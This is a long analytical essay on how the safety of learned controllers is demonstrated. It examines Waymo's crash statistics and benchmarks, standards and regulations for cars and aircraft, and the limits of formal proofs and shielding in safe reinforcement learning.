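Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, and a driverless fleet has 18 over the same distance. The reduction is 82 per cent, but the fleet may have been lucky or unlucky. If its long-run average were 10.7 crashes, it would have 18 or more only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if the average were 28.4, it would have 18 or fewer equally rarely. Comparing these two averages with the 100 human crashes gives a 95 per cent interval for the reduction of roughly 72 to 89 per cent.

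This interval is calculated as if the 100 were exact. If the right number were 60, the reduction would be 70 per cent, with an interval of about 53 to 82 per cent. More driving by the fleet would not correct an error in this number.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo's Safety Impact page covers crashes in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, regardless of who was at fault.

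| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If the benchmark is right, the interval for the reduction is roughly 85 to 99 per cent, even with so few crashes.

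The benchmark comes from police crash records for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense areas. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to police, but it does not correct the rates for other outcomes. Both the Waymo and human figures exclude freeway driving, so the table provides no evidence about it.

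Waymo's researchers wrote the peer-reviewed studies behind this method. A newer study, *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, accepted by *Traffic Injury Prevention*), also matched the time of driving and covers 127 million miles through September 2025. It found reductions of 82 per cent for injury crashes, 86 per cent for airbag deployments and 90 per cent for serious or fatal injuries, with an interval of 78 to 100 per cent for the last figure.

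Time of day matters because human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo drives about four times as large a share of its miles overnight as people do, according to Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*. People who drove at the same times and places as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver.

Human crash rates are high at night partly because some drivers are drunk or tired. The study therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars crash less than the people who now drive at night, which is weaker than the claim that they crash less than a sober, attentive driver would. Waymo replies that nobody has good data on how many miles sober drivers drive. To compare its cars with an attentive driver, it uses simulation tests with the NIEON model, which represents a driver who is always attentive.

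Insurance claims are a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re, carried out with Waymo, that covered 25.3 million miles. Property-damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for the overall driving population, and bodily-injury claims were 92 per cent lower. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when compared with people driving the newest cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference.

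### An independent count

Waymo must report even minor contact that people would rarely report to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes from all driverless-car developers between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which made the test harder for Waymo.

Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 per cent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The judgements were partly subjective, and the study still relies on mileage that Waymo supplied.

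The results by city vary much more. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 3 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure comes from only two crashes, so the true rate there could be anywhere from almost 90 per cent below the human rate to nearly four times as high. San Francisco had 25 crashes, and the interval for its reduction is roughly 4 to 58 per cent.

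Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller difference in San Francisco. It also quotes Waymo welcoming the study as confirmation of the company's own research.

The choice of benchmark has an even larger effect. The table compares Waymo's latest injury crash rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, with three rates for human drivers.

| Human benchmark for San Francisco | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
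|---|---|---|
| Police reports, from Teoh and colleagues | 1.27 | 47% |
| The same, corrected for 32 per cent unreported | 1.87 | 64% |
| Waymo's benchmark | 6.71 | 90% |

The first row understates Waymo's advantage, because Waymo's count includes alleged minor injuries that might never reach a police database. The periods also differ. But correcting for unreported crashes closes only a small part of the gap between the first and last rows. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo's benchmark accounts for how much its cars drive in the dense centre. Waymo has the lower rate in every row, but the size of its advantage is much less certain than its confidence intervals imply.

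Comparing types of crash provides another check. Waymo's data show 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, against an expected 169. In most of the front-to-rear crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, another vehicle ran into the Waymo, and better driving by the robotaxi can prevent only some of those.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found the same pattern across all US operators of driverless cars. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were the striking vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Jang found no sign in how the cars were moving at impact that driverless cars had braked so abruptly that others hit them, which would make the ratio look too good.

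### Empty cars and tow trucks

A robotaxi often drives without anyone inside, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. In Jang's comparison, 28 per cent of the crashes of driverless cars caused an injury, against 66 per cent of those of human-driven cars. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people in them, the share rose to 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap.

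Waymo replies that its injury figures include pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Airbag deployments in any vehicle fell by 82 per cent, as did injury crashes, so empty seats can't explain most of the reduction. Having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, as Teoh and colleagues note, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it out.

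Other flaws in the data make driverless cars look worse. Researchers often treat a crash as severe if a vehicle needed towing, but robotaxi companies tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even after slight damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. When any tow counted as severe, reversing crashes' share of severe crashes was about ten times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. When only the other vehicle's tow counted, none of the severe driverless crashes involved reversing.

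### How much of the record belongs to the current software?

A fleet total combines miles from many software versions. Suppose 270 million miles are spread evenly over ten releases, so the current release has driven 27 million. If nobody died in those miles, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. The other 243 million miles are evidence for the current release's safety only if there is reason to think it is at least as safe as the earlier ones.

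An update weakens the evidence about injuries much less. Over 27 million miles, Waymo's published rates imply about 18 injury crashes, compared with about 102 at its benchmark rate. These counts are almost the same as those in the worked comparison, so a single release could show a reduction of roughly 72 to 89 per cent over that distance, without data from earlier releases.

Waymo's main figures pool all software releases. The company says that splitting them would weaken the statistics and that researchers have long pooled data this way, for example in studies of automatic braking systems from several manufacturers. It also says that recent miles make up most of the total. Its disclosures support this, since the total was 170.7 million miles in December 2025 and grew by about 100 million in the next six months. Waymo relies on its readiness tests, not the pooled record, to decide whether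 a new version is safe enough to release.

One way to use older miles is to discount them. If each of the 243 million counts as half a mile, the current version has the equivalent of 148.5 million, and the bound falls from 11 to about 2 deaths per 100 million miles. The difficulty is justifying the half. It needs evidence from outside the crash record:

- The engineers know what changed, and the roads, sensors and fallback systems are the same.
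- In closed-loop simulation, the new version does at least as well as the old one in each group of dangerous scenarios, including those the old version already handled.
- Its early miles on the road show no increase in injuries or in less serious events.

A corrected map or a new speed limit in one area can meet these conditions fairly easily. Retraining an end-to-end network is harder to justify because it can change the car's behaviour anywhere. Evidence about an unchanged collision checker carries over better to the retrained system, as does evidence about a Simplex monitor.

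The pooled record is also evidence about how the company produces releases. If ten versions in a row have been safe, the next one probably will be too. But ten is a small sample, and the share of bad releases could plausibly be as high as 26 per cent. At that rate, ten safe releases in a row would still have about a 5 per cent chance of occurring, since (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. The eleventh version therefore still needs its own tests.

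Those tests affect how much confidence a new version's first miles can add. A contributor to the discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes work that revisits Kalra and Paddock's problem by taking prior evidence into account, because nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it. Suppose testing leaves engineers 90 per cent sure that a new version causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, with a 10 per cent chance that the rate is 5. After 27 million death-free miles, the chance that the rate is 5 falls to about 3 per cent. If they had started out thinking the two rates equally likely, it would still be 23 per cent.

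A large fleet can at least reveal a bad update quickly. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a release that doubled the rate of injury crashes would raise the number in its first month from about 11 to about 22. A fleet a hundredth of the size would need more than eight years to gather the same evidence.

### A low average and a repeated fault

If a single fault caused an extra injury crash every 10 million miles, Waymo's injury crash rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, and its reduction relative to human drivers would fall from 82 to 80 per cent. Over 271 million miles, the fault would cause about 27 injury crashes, but the fleet would still look far safer than human drivers.

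Some faults do not affect the average crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions from the cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and its crash comparison excludes freeways anyway. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone also does not raise the crash rate. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, a 2026 article, describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such delays rarely appear in the federal crash data.

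Waymo says its statistics include crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo. These statistics cover the danger a stopped car poses to traffic, but not the harm to a patient whose ambulance it delays. A company therefore has to count events by cause, including those without contact, and fix a repeated fault even when its average crash rate is excellent.

### Tesla, Wayve and end-to-end driving

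These tests also apply to companies that use end-to-end networks. Most of Tesla's miles come from customers who must watch the road and take over when necessary, so the crash rate measures the software and the driver together.

Suppose the software alone would crash once every 50,000 miles, and a supervising person prevents 99 of every 100 crashes. The supervised cars then crash once every 5 million miles. The human drivers studied by Teoh and colleagues had a police-reported crash about every 246,000 miles. The supervised cars therefore look about 20 times as safe as those drivers, even though the software alone would crash about five times as often.

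A low crash rate under human supervision is useful to somebody buying driver assistance, but it isn't enough to justify removing the driver. Engineers also need to know how often drivers took over and what would have happened if they hadn't. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that automated test cars with safety drivers in San Francisco crashed about as often as human drivers, but that result doesn't show how much of the safety came from the software and how much from the supervision.

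Counting only crashes with airbag deployments also misses many injuries. A car can badly injure a pedestrian without deploying an airbag, for example. Waymo's figures imply about 80 crashes with an airbag deployment and about 180 with an injury, so at least 100 injury crashes involved no airbag deployment.

A comparison of crash rates is misleading if the two rates count different kinds of crashes. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers' own airbags deploy in 1.06 crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 4.06 police-reported crashes of all kinds per million miles. A company that compared its own airbag crashes with all police-reported human crashes could claim a reduction of about 74 per cent even if its cars drove exactly like people.

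Differences in road type can have a similar effect. Awan reports that the human fatal-crash rate across 50 large US urban areas is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. Suppose people drive 30 per cent of their miles on freeways and a supervised system drives 90 per cent of its miles there. If the system is exactly as safe as people on each type of road, its overall fatal-crash rate will still be 41 per cent lower than theirs.

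Tesla's robotaxis avoid the first problem only on trips with no employee on board to step in. US operators of automated cars have to report crashes to NHTSA, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. Ten robotaxi crashes could be a very good or very bad record, depending on how many miles the cars drove. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other operators published little or no mileage. Jang's method can compare the types of crashes without mileage, but not how often they happen.

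The British company Wayve develops driving software for other manufacturers' cars. If the same network runs in several car models, which may have different sensors and brakes, miles driven in one model need justification before they count as evidence of safety in another. Miles driven in London with a driver would also be weak evidence for the safety of a driverless service in a different city.

Neither company would need to drive as many miles as Waymo to produce useful evidence about injuries. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers had 1.49 injury crashes per million miles. If a driverless fleet's true rate were half that, Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that the fleet would need about 8.3 million miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the improvement. A fleet of 500 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover that distance in less than six months. The company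 would also have to publish the mileage, the roads driven and the software versions, and keep the software similar enough for the miles to be combined.

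## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

Regulators usually have to decide about a driverless car or a learned flight controller long before it has a crash record like Waymo's, so they and other assessors look at hazard analyses, test results, the company's procedures and its plans for monitoring the system in service. None of the main standards or regulations for cars and aircraft requires a formal proof about the learned part.

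### Four standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still prevent the harm. The ratings run from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development. For software rated C or D, the standard recommends formal verification as one of several methods, but a company can justify using others.

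ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken. Many of a trained network's mistakes are of this kind, such as failing to recognise a person in dark clothes even though the camera works perfectly. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI, including on whether the training data represent the conditions of use.

UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists topics that the case must address and calls for an independent assessment, but sets no pass/fail criteria for driving performance. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash.

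Suppose a company claims that its car yields to pedestrians at night. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 lead to very different evidence for this claim:

| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cause of failure | The camera or computer stops working | The network misses a person in dark clothes |
| Analysis | Which faults could hide a pedestrian, and how the car detects them | Which conditions could cause a miss, such as glare, rain or a dark coat |
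| Tests | Disconnect the camera and check that the car stops safely | Drive and simulate these conditions, and search for others |
| Numerical target | For the strictest rating, fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours | A limit on the remaining risk, which the company sets and justifies |

A car that uses a camera to detect pedestrians needs evidence under both ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, and ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by electrical and electronic faults. Even with excellent hardware, the car could hit people in dark coats at night because it fails to detect them. Night tests done for ISO 21448 address that risk, but their results apply only while the camera works, so the developer also needs ISO 26262 evidence to cover camera faults.

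### "Absence of unreasonable risk"

Waymo calls this phrase the current definition of safety in both industry and regulation. Its practical meaning depends on which driver the vehicle is compared with. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The new UN rules use a stricter comparison, a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A car could be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one, as with Waymo's night-time figures.

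The EU regulation also suggests a threshold of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. At an average of 25 mph, this is one death per 250 million miles, or 0.4 per 100 million. By the 3/n rule, a company would need 30 million hours without a death to show statistically that it meets the threshold. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running 12 hours a day, would take more than four and a half years to drive that many hours. A company applying for its first approval can't have this evidence, so the assessor has to rely on simulation, track tests and the company's reasoning.

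### Approval before use

In the EU, a national authority must approve a type of driverless vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The authority or its technical service audits the company's safety management, spot-checks the safety argument, and tests the vehicle on a track and in traffic. It also simulates faults in individual components to see how the vehicle reacts. Simulation can support the safety argument but can't replace the required physical tests.

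Some of the requirements are very specific. If a pedestrian steps into the vehicle's path, the vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is at least

v/2β + ρ + τ/2

where v is the vehicle's speed, β is its braking (6 m/s²), ρ is the time before it starts to brake (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the result is 1.41 seconds, so the vehicle has to be able to stop for somebody who steps out about 20 m ahead. This applies only if the person was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, but it applies whatever the environmental conditions, so darkness is no excuse. If the pedestrian was hidden, the vehicle must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

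An authority can test all this without knowing anything about the network's weights. For the safety analysis, the regulation suggests established methods such as fault trees, which trace a possible accident back to its causes. It doesn't mention proofs about neural networks.

In the EU, manufacturers can register up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to lift this limit only for automated parking, at up to 30 km/h.

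The UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving in June 2026. The rules require an audited safety management system, credible test methods, monitoring in service and a data recorder, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on these requirements and the safety case than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

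The rules come in two versions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's approvals. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to it, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027, and won't if more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The other version, Global Technical Regulation 26, has no direct legal force. Each country that signed the underlying agreement, including the United States, has to decide through its own process whether to adopt it, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

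### Self-certification and recalls

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate later and order a recall if it finds a defect. The standards cover things such as brakes and crash protection but don't yet set a level of performance for driving software. A company can therefore add such software to a car that already meets the standards without asking NHTSA to approve how the software drives.

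A vehicle without a steering wheel or other required equipment may need an exemption. NHTSA used to set fixed conditions for a vehicle's whole life. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), it now issues operating permissions that it can expand or restrict as the software and its operational design domain (ODD) change. Companies must also report certain crashes, which the agency often used to learn about from the news.

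The SELF DRIVE Act, the leading bill in Congress, would require safety cases, but the House committee responsible for vehicle safety left major provisions on automated vehicles out of the package it passed (Holland & Knight, 2026). In July, the US transportation secretary called for mandatory safety management systems, according to a later Holland & Knight alert (2026). NHTSA has started to revise the federal standards for automated vehicles and to develop performance requirements for their driving systems. Its planned guidance on safety cases and safety management is voluntary.

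Under rules California finalised on 28 April 2026, a company must test its autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply for a permit before deploying them. Each stage requires at least 50,000 test miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, along with a structured safety case, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Some of the rules took effect at once. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says that others will follow in phases.

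The mileage minimum is weak statistical evidence. Even 50,000 miles without an injury crash would support only the claim that the rate is below 60 per million miles, a limit about 40 times the police-reported rate for human drivers in Waymo's cities. The safety case has to cover rare problems, since that mileage can reveal only frequent ones. The DMV can also restrict a permit later, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving.

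| Rules | Check before use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval authority | Not yet in force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval authority | In force, with a limit on numbers |
| US federal law | Manufacturer certifies the vehicle | In force, with no performance standard for driving software |
| California permits | DMV | Adopted, with some parts phased in |

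### Why aviation's software rules don't fit

Aircraft software usually has to meet DO-178C, a standard that depends on tracing requirements to code. Engineers write down what the software must do, break this into smaller requirements, and link each one to the lines of code that implement it. They then test the software against the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run.

This measurement does not serve its purpose for a trained network. Each hidden unit in the neural version of ACAS Xu runs the same short instruction, so two tests, one with the unit on and one with it off, exercise every branch of the code. But those tests may have tried only a handful of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of units being on or off. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and engineers cannot trace the value of a particular weight, such as 0.32, to a requirement.

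Engineers can still use DO-178C to check that the aircraft's computer runs the network correctly, but they need something else to show that it is the right network. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* analyses why engineers can't reliably use existing standards for AI. DO-333, an optional supplement to DO-178C, lets companies replace some tests of ordinary software with formal analysis.

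SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been developing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They opened a draft for comment in August 2025, when they were aiming to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's undated working group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. It still appears to be unpublished, so applicants can't yet rely on it.

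### What aviation regulators ask for

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, has gone furthest in describing the missing evidence. It asks where the training data came from and whether they represent the conditions of use. The applicant must also show that the network works on new data (generalisation) and copes with disturbed inputs (robustness). A proof like those for ACAS Xu could support a robustness claim, but EASA (2026) lists testing and monitoring among the expected evidence and doesn't mention proof.

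EASA matches the evidence to how much people rely on the system. AI assists a person at Level 1, acts under human oversight at Level 2, and may act with little or no human intervention at Level 3. EASA published guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024 and proposed a new version in June 2026. It issued its first formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. A second, for specific areas of aviation, was due in 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025).

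The proposal covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with correct answers, so it would suit a network that imitates the ACAS Xu table. In September 2026, EASA still described reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train the dogfighting agents on the X-62A, as an emerging technology. A civil controller trained that way would therefore probably leave more questions open.

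The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan and does not set approval requirements. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before use from those that keep learning in flight, and favours starting with low-risk uses. A fixed network is much easier to assess because the aircraft flies with the same weights that were tested.

ASTM F3269, the standard for switching to a backup controller, lets engineers avoid much of the difficulty of verifying a neural network. They can apply conventional software assurance to the monitor, the switch and the backup. Where proof is useful, it can cover these simpler parts instead of the network. Engineers still need evidence that the monitor triggers the switch in time and that the backup can recover the aircraft.

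### Do companies choose their own evidence?

Critics of safety cases say that a company can pick the evidence that makes it look good. The EU regulation partly supports this criticism, because the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria. For automated parking, the manufacturer also specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, so a company with a poor detector has a reason to specify a larger object.

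The approval authority limits this freedom. It can test any of the performance requirements, add its own scenarios and, for parking, set the pass marks. But spot checks can miss failures. If a car fails in 5 per cent of scenarios, an authority that picks 20 at random has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no failure. It would need to pick about 60 to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

The criticism is strongest when no outsider has to see the case. According to Smart Cities Dive, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told Congress that the draft SELF DRIVE Act didn't require companies to submit their safety cases routinely. A case that isn't submitted might still help the company's engineers, but nobody outside the company could reject it before the cars went on the road.

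In September 2026, the UK pointed out that some requirements in UN Regulation 185 have no instructions for assessing them, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Even strict authorities could therefore accept quite different evidence for the same requirement.

### Can fixed rules keep up?

Fixed rules draw the opposite complaint, that they go out of date. NHTSA found static conditions impractical because a small, slow service can grow into something entirely different. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be "stated in objective terms". Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* says a safety-case requirement would be a federal standard "like no other".

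This is a good argument against rules that prescribe a design or fix the conditions of use, but a much weaker one against rules that specify results. A requirement to stop for a pedestrian 20 m ahead applies equally to hand-written software, a modular system or an end-to-end network, and an authority can test compliance again after every update.

Fixed tests can't cover every danger. The EU regulation requires a vehicle to aim to stop after a crash and then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a halt in the safest possible place. The Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian during an attempt to pull over after a collision, so a reviewer who checked only for such a manoeuvre might have approved it. A hazard analysis that included the possibility of a person under the car would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

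Regulators therefore need both fixed tests and a safety case, and someone other than the manufacturer should supply the fixed tests. Regulators could also choose what companies measure in service. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A regulator that tracked such a measure could notice a bad update before injuries accumulated, although these results still need testing on other data.

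End-to-end networks make the assessment harder. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN group to consider specific requirements for them, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a decision or find the cause of a crash. The Netherlands proposed regulating AI mainly through a company's procedures, which would avoid a new approval for each model update. This approach would be faster, but the authority would have less evidence about the particular network on the road.

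### What an assessor can inspect

EU manufacturers divide their documents into three parts. A short description becomes part of the approval, and a fuller package goes to the authority. The most sensitive analyses stay with the manufacturer, but inspectors can read them, for example at its offices. The manufacturer must keep this material for ten years after production ends.

Inspectors can also use the vehicle's own records, which must include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and failures, along with the software version running at the time. If an authority also had the mileage for each version, it could calculate a separate event rate for each one, whereas Waymo's public figures combine all releases.

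The public sees much less of the evidence than regulators and assessors do. NHTSA publishes recall reports and crash data, but companies can ask it to keep business information confidential. An independent assessor hired under UL 4600 may read the whole safety case but not be free to publish it, so the public may learn that a car was checked but not which tests it nearly failed.

Confidentiality can also be a problem between companies. The UK has suggested that authorities might approve driving software separately from the car, which would suit a supplier such as Wayve and avoid repeating the assessment for every car model. But the supplier might withhold information that the carmaker needs, and it could be unclear who is legally responsible after a crash. The software would still need to be validated in each car model, since their cameras may differ.

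## Whether and why formal guarantees play a small part

Of eight learned controllers with a substantial public record, only the neural version of ACAS Xu comes with published proofs about its networks, and it is still a prototype.

| System and status | Proof | Limits on harm | Tests | What the argument would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ACAS Xu, prototype | Properties of single networks; closed-loop safety of a rounded version at high speeds | In the hybrid versions, stored table entries | Over a million simulated encounters | Without proof or an exhaustive comparison, knowledge of where to trust the network; without the table, approved advice elsewhere; without simulation, a failure rate |
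| Google's cooling, in service | None public | Local checks, failover, operators; how often they act is not public | Live use, first as advice only | Without the limits, protection from wrong predictions; without the tests, evidence of savings |
| Yokkaichi column, in service | None public | Interlocks, command limits, operators; independence of the interlocks is not public | Simulator, past data, six months of advice, 35-day trial | Without the limits, protection from bad commands; without the tests, evidence that upsets are rare |
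| X-62A dogfights, field trial | None public | Safety pilots and automatic trips; whether any trips occurred is not public | Simulation and 21 flights | Without the limits, a way to recover from a bad agent; without the tests, any reason to fly it near another aircraft |
| Waymo's robotaxis, in service | None public | Validation layer, safe stops, operating limits; the layer's rejection rate is not public | Simulation, track tests, 271 million driverless miles | Without the limits, a way to contain known faults; without the tests, evidence about emergencies and crash rates |
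| Loon's balloons, in service until 2021 | None public | Pressure limits, cutters, engineers | Simulation and a 39-day trial | Without the limits, protection for people below; without the tests, evidence of better steering |
| TCV plasma control, field trial | None public | A vessel that can survive a disruption; interlocks are not public | Simulation and real discharges | Without the vessel's tolerance, most of the argument; without the tests, evidence that the policy works on real plasma |
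| Digit, in service behind barriers | None public | Barriers, safety computer, controlled stop | Simulation and 65,000 working hours; fall rate is not public | Without the barriers, protection for bystanders; without the tests, evidence that it can do the job |

The last seven systems in the table have no public proof. Even the ACAS Xu networks were trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning (RL), so none of the eight safety arguments relies on formal safe RL. There are several possible reasons, which apply to some systems more than others.

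### Hazards that are hard to define

A proof requires an exact statement of what must not happen. Zheng and colleagues describe a "specification bottleneck", in which instructions such as "maintain a safe distance" become precise only when somebody adds context. Driving involves many such instructions. A robotaxi can block an ambulance without hitting anything, so a proof that it never collides would not rule out that harm. A rule can also be exact but badly chosen. In San Francisco, a Cruise car misclassified a crash as a side impact and pulled over, dragging a pedestrian. A proof that the car always pulled over after a side impact would not have prevented this.

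But tests need a pass mark too, so vague requirements weaken tests as well as proofs. Several hazards in the table are also easy to define. For example, the water in a supply pipe must stay below 45°F, and the liquid in a column must stay below a set level. Yet nobody has published a proof for those controllers either. The difficulty of defining hazards explains a good deal of why proofs are rare for cars, but very little of why they are rare for industrial plants.

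### Models that don't match the machine

Shields usually rely on engineers knowing how the plant behaves wherever safety is at stake. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) says that engineers seldom know this in practice.

For example, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained a network in simulation to turn the small German satellite InnoCube by changing the speed of three spinning wheels. In orbit, a wheel could take up to about 20 seconds to respond after start-up, and its measured speed could jump by more than 150 rpm. The simulation included neither effect. The network still worked, but a proof based on the same simulation would not have applied during that delay.

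Researchers are trying to weaken the assumption. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate the plant's behaviour from samples and build a shield for the worst behaviour consistent with those samples, so its guarantee holds with high confidence. *RECREG* (2026) has a mode that learns which situations are dangerous without learning a model of the plant.

A wrong model undermines simulation just as much as proof, so it is also an odd reason to reject proofs while trusting simulation. Engineers trust simulation partly because they check it against hardware in stages. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026), Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues ran a learned satellite controller thousands of times in simple simulations, ten times on the flight processor and eight times with real control hardware. The processor tests showed that the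 software calculated its pointing commands incorrectly and sent commands too often for the satellite to settle. Engineers could check the model behind a proof in the same way.

### Perception outside the proof

As with RSS, a proof about a car's driving decisions doesn't cover a pedestrian that the perception software misses. Zheng and colleagues consider this gap between the physical world and its description one of the main research problems.

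Ordinary sensors cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a safety filter relies on 13 measured quantities, each with a range that contains the true value 95 per cent of the time. Wan and colleagues point out that if the errors are independent, all 13 ranges are right with a probability of only

0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51

A proof that assumes all 13 are right would therefore apply only about half the time.

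Perception can't fully explain why formal guarantees play a small part. The controllers at Yokkaichi and on TCV don't have to recognise pedestrians, and they have no published proofs either. Even in a car, a proof can assume the size of the perception error, and tests can measure it. The proof would still be useful because it would show how early the car must brake for the objects it detects.

### The cost of checking

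Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues consider proofs about neural networks impractical for complex spacecraft because the methods handle only small state spaces and short periods. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of tools for aircraft collision avoidance in which no tool was both complete and able to handle large problems.

Building a shield doesn't require analyzing the network's weights, but the number of states to analyze can grow very quickly with the size of the system. The game for one hot-water tank has 602 states. Two tanks that share a pipe could need 602², or 362,404, and five could need about 79 trillion. The TCV policy reads more than 90 measurements, so dividing each into just ten levels would give over 10⁹⁰ combinations. For models that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) describes exact analysis as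 intractable even under serious restrictions. There are also few tools for building shields. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies only one, Tempest, that handles environments involving chance.

Yet many learned controllers are small. InnoCube's network file is about 105 kilobytes. Bak and Tran showed with ACAS Xu that a closed-loop proof doesn't have to analyse the network's weights. Engineers can also reduce the number of states by leaving out variables that don't affect the hazard, such as the colour of the tank or the price of electricity. The effort of verification is a strong reason not to verify Waymo's whole driving model, but a weak one for not proving that a pump's controller respects a level limit.

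### Averages that hide a disaster

Much of safe RL limits an expected cost. A policy can stay within such a limit and still do serious harm on rare occasions, as with the overheating water tank. *RECREG* says this approach is often inappropriate where safety is critical, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* calls it unsuitable for such uses.

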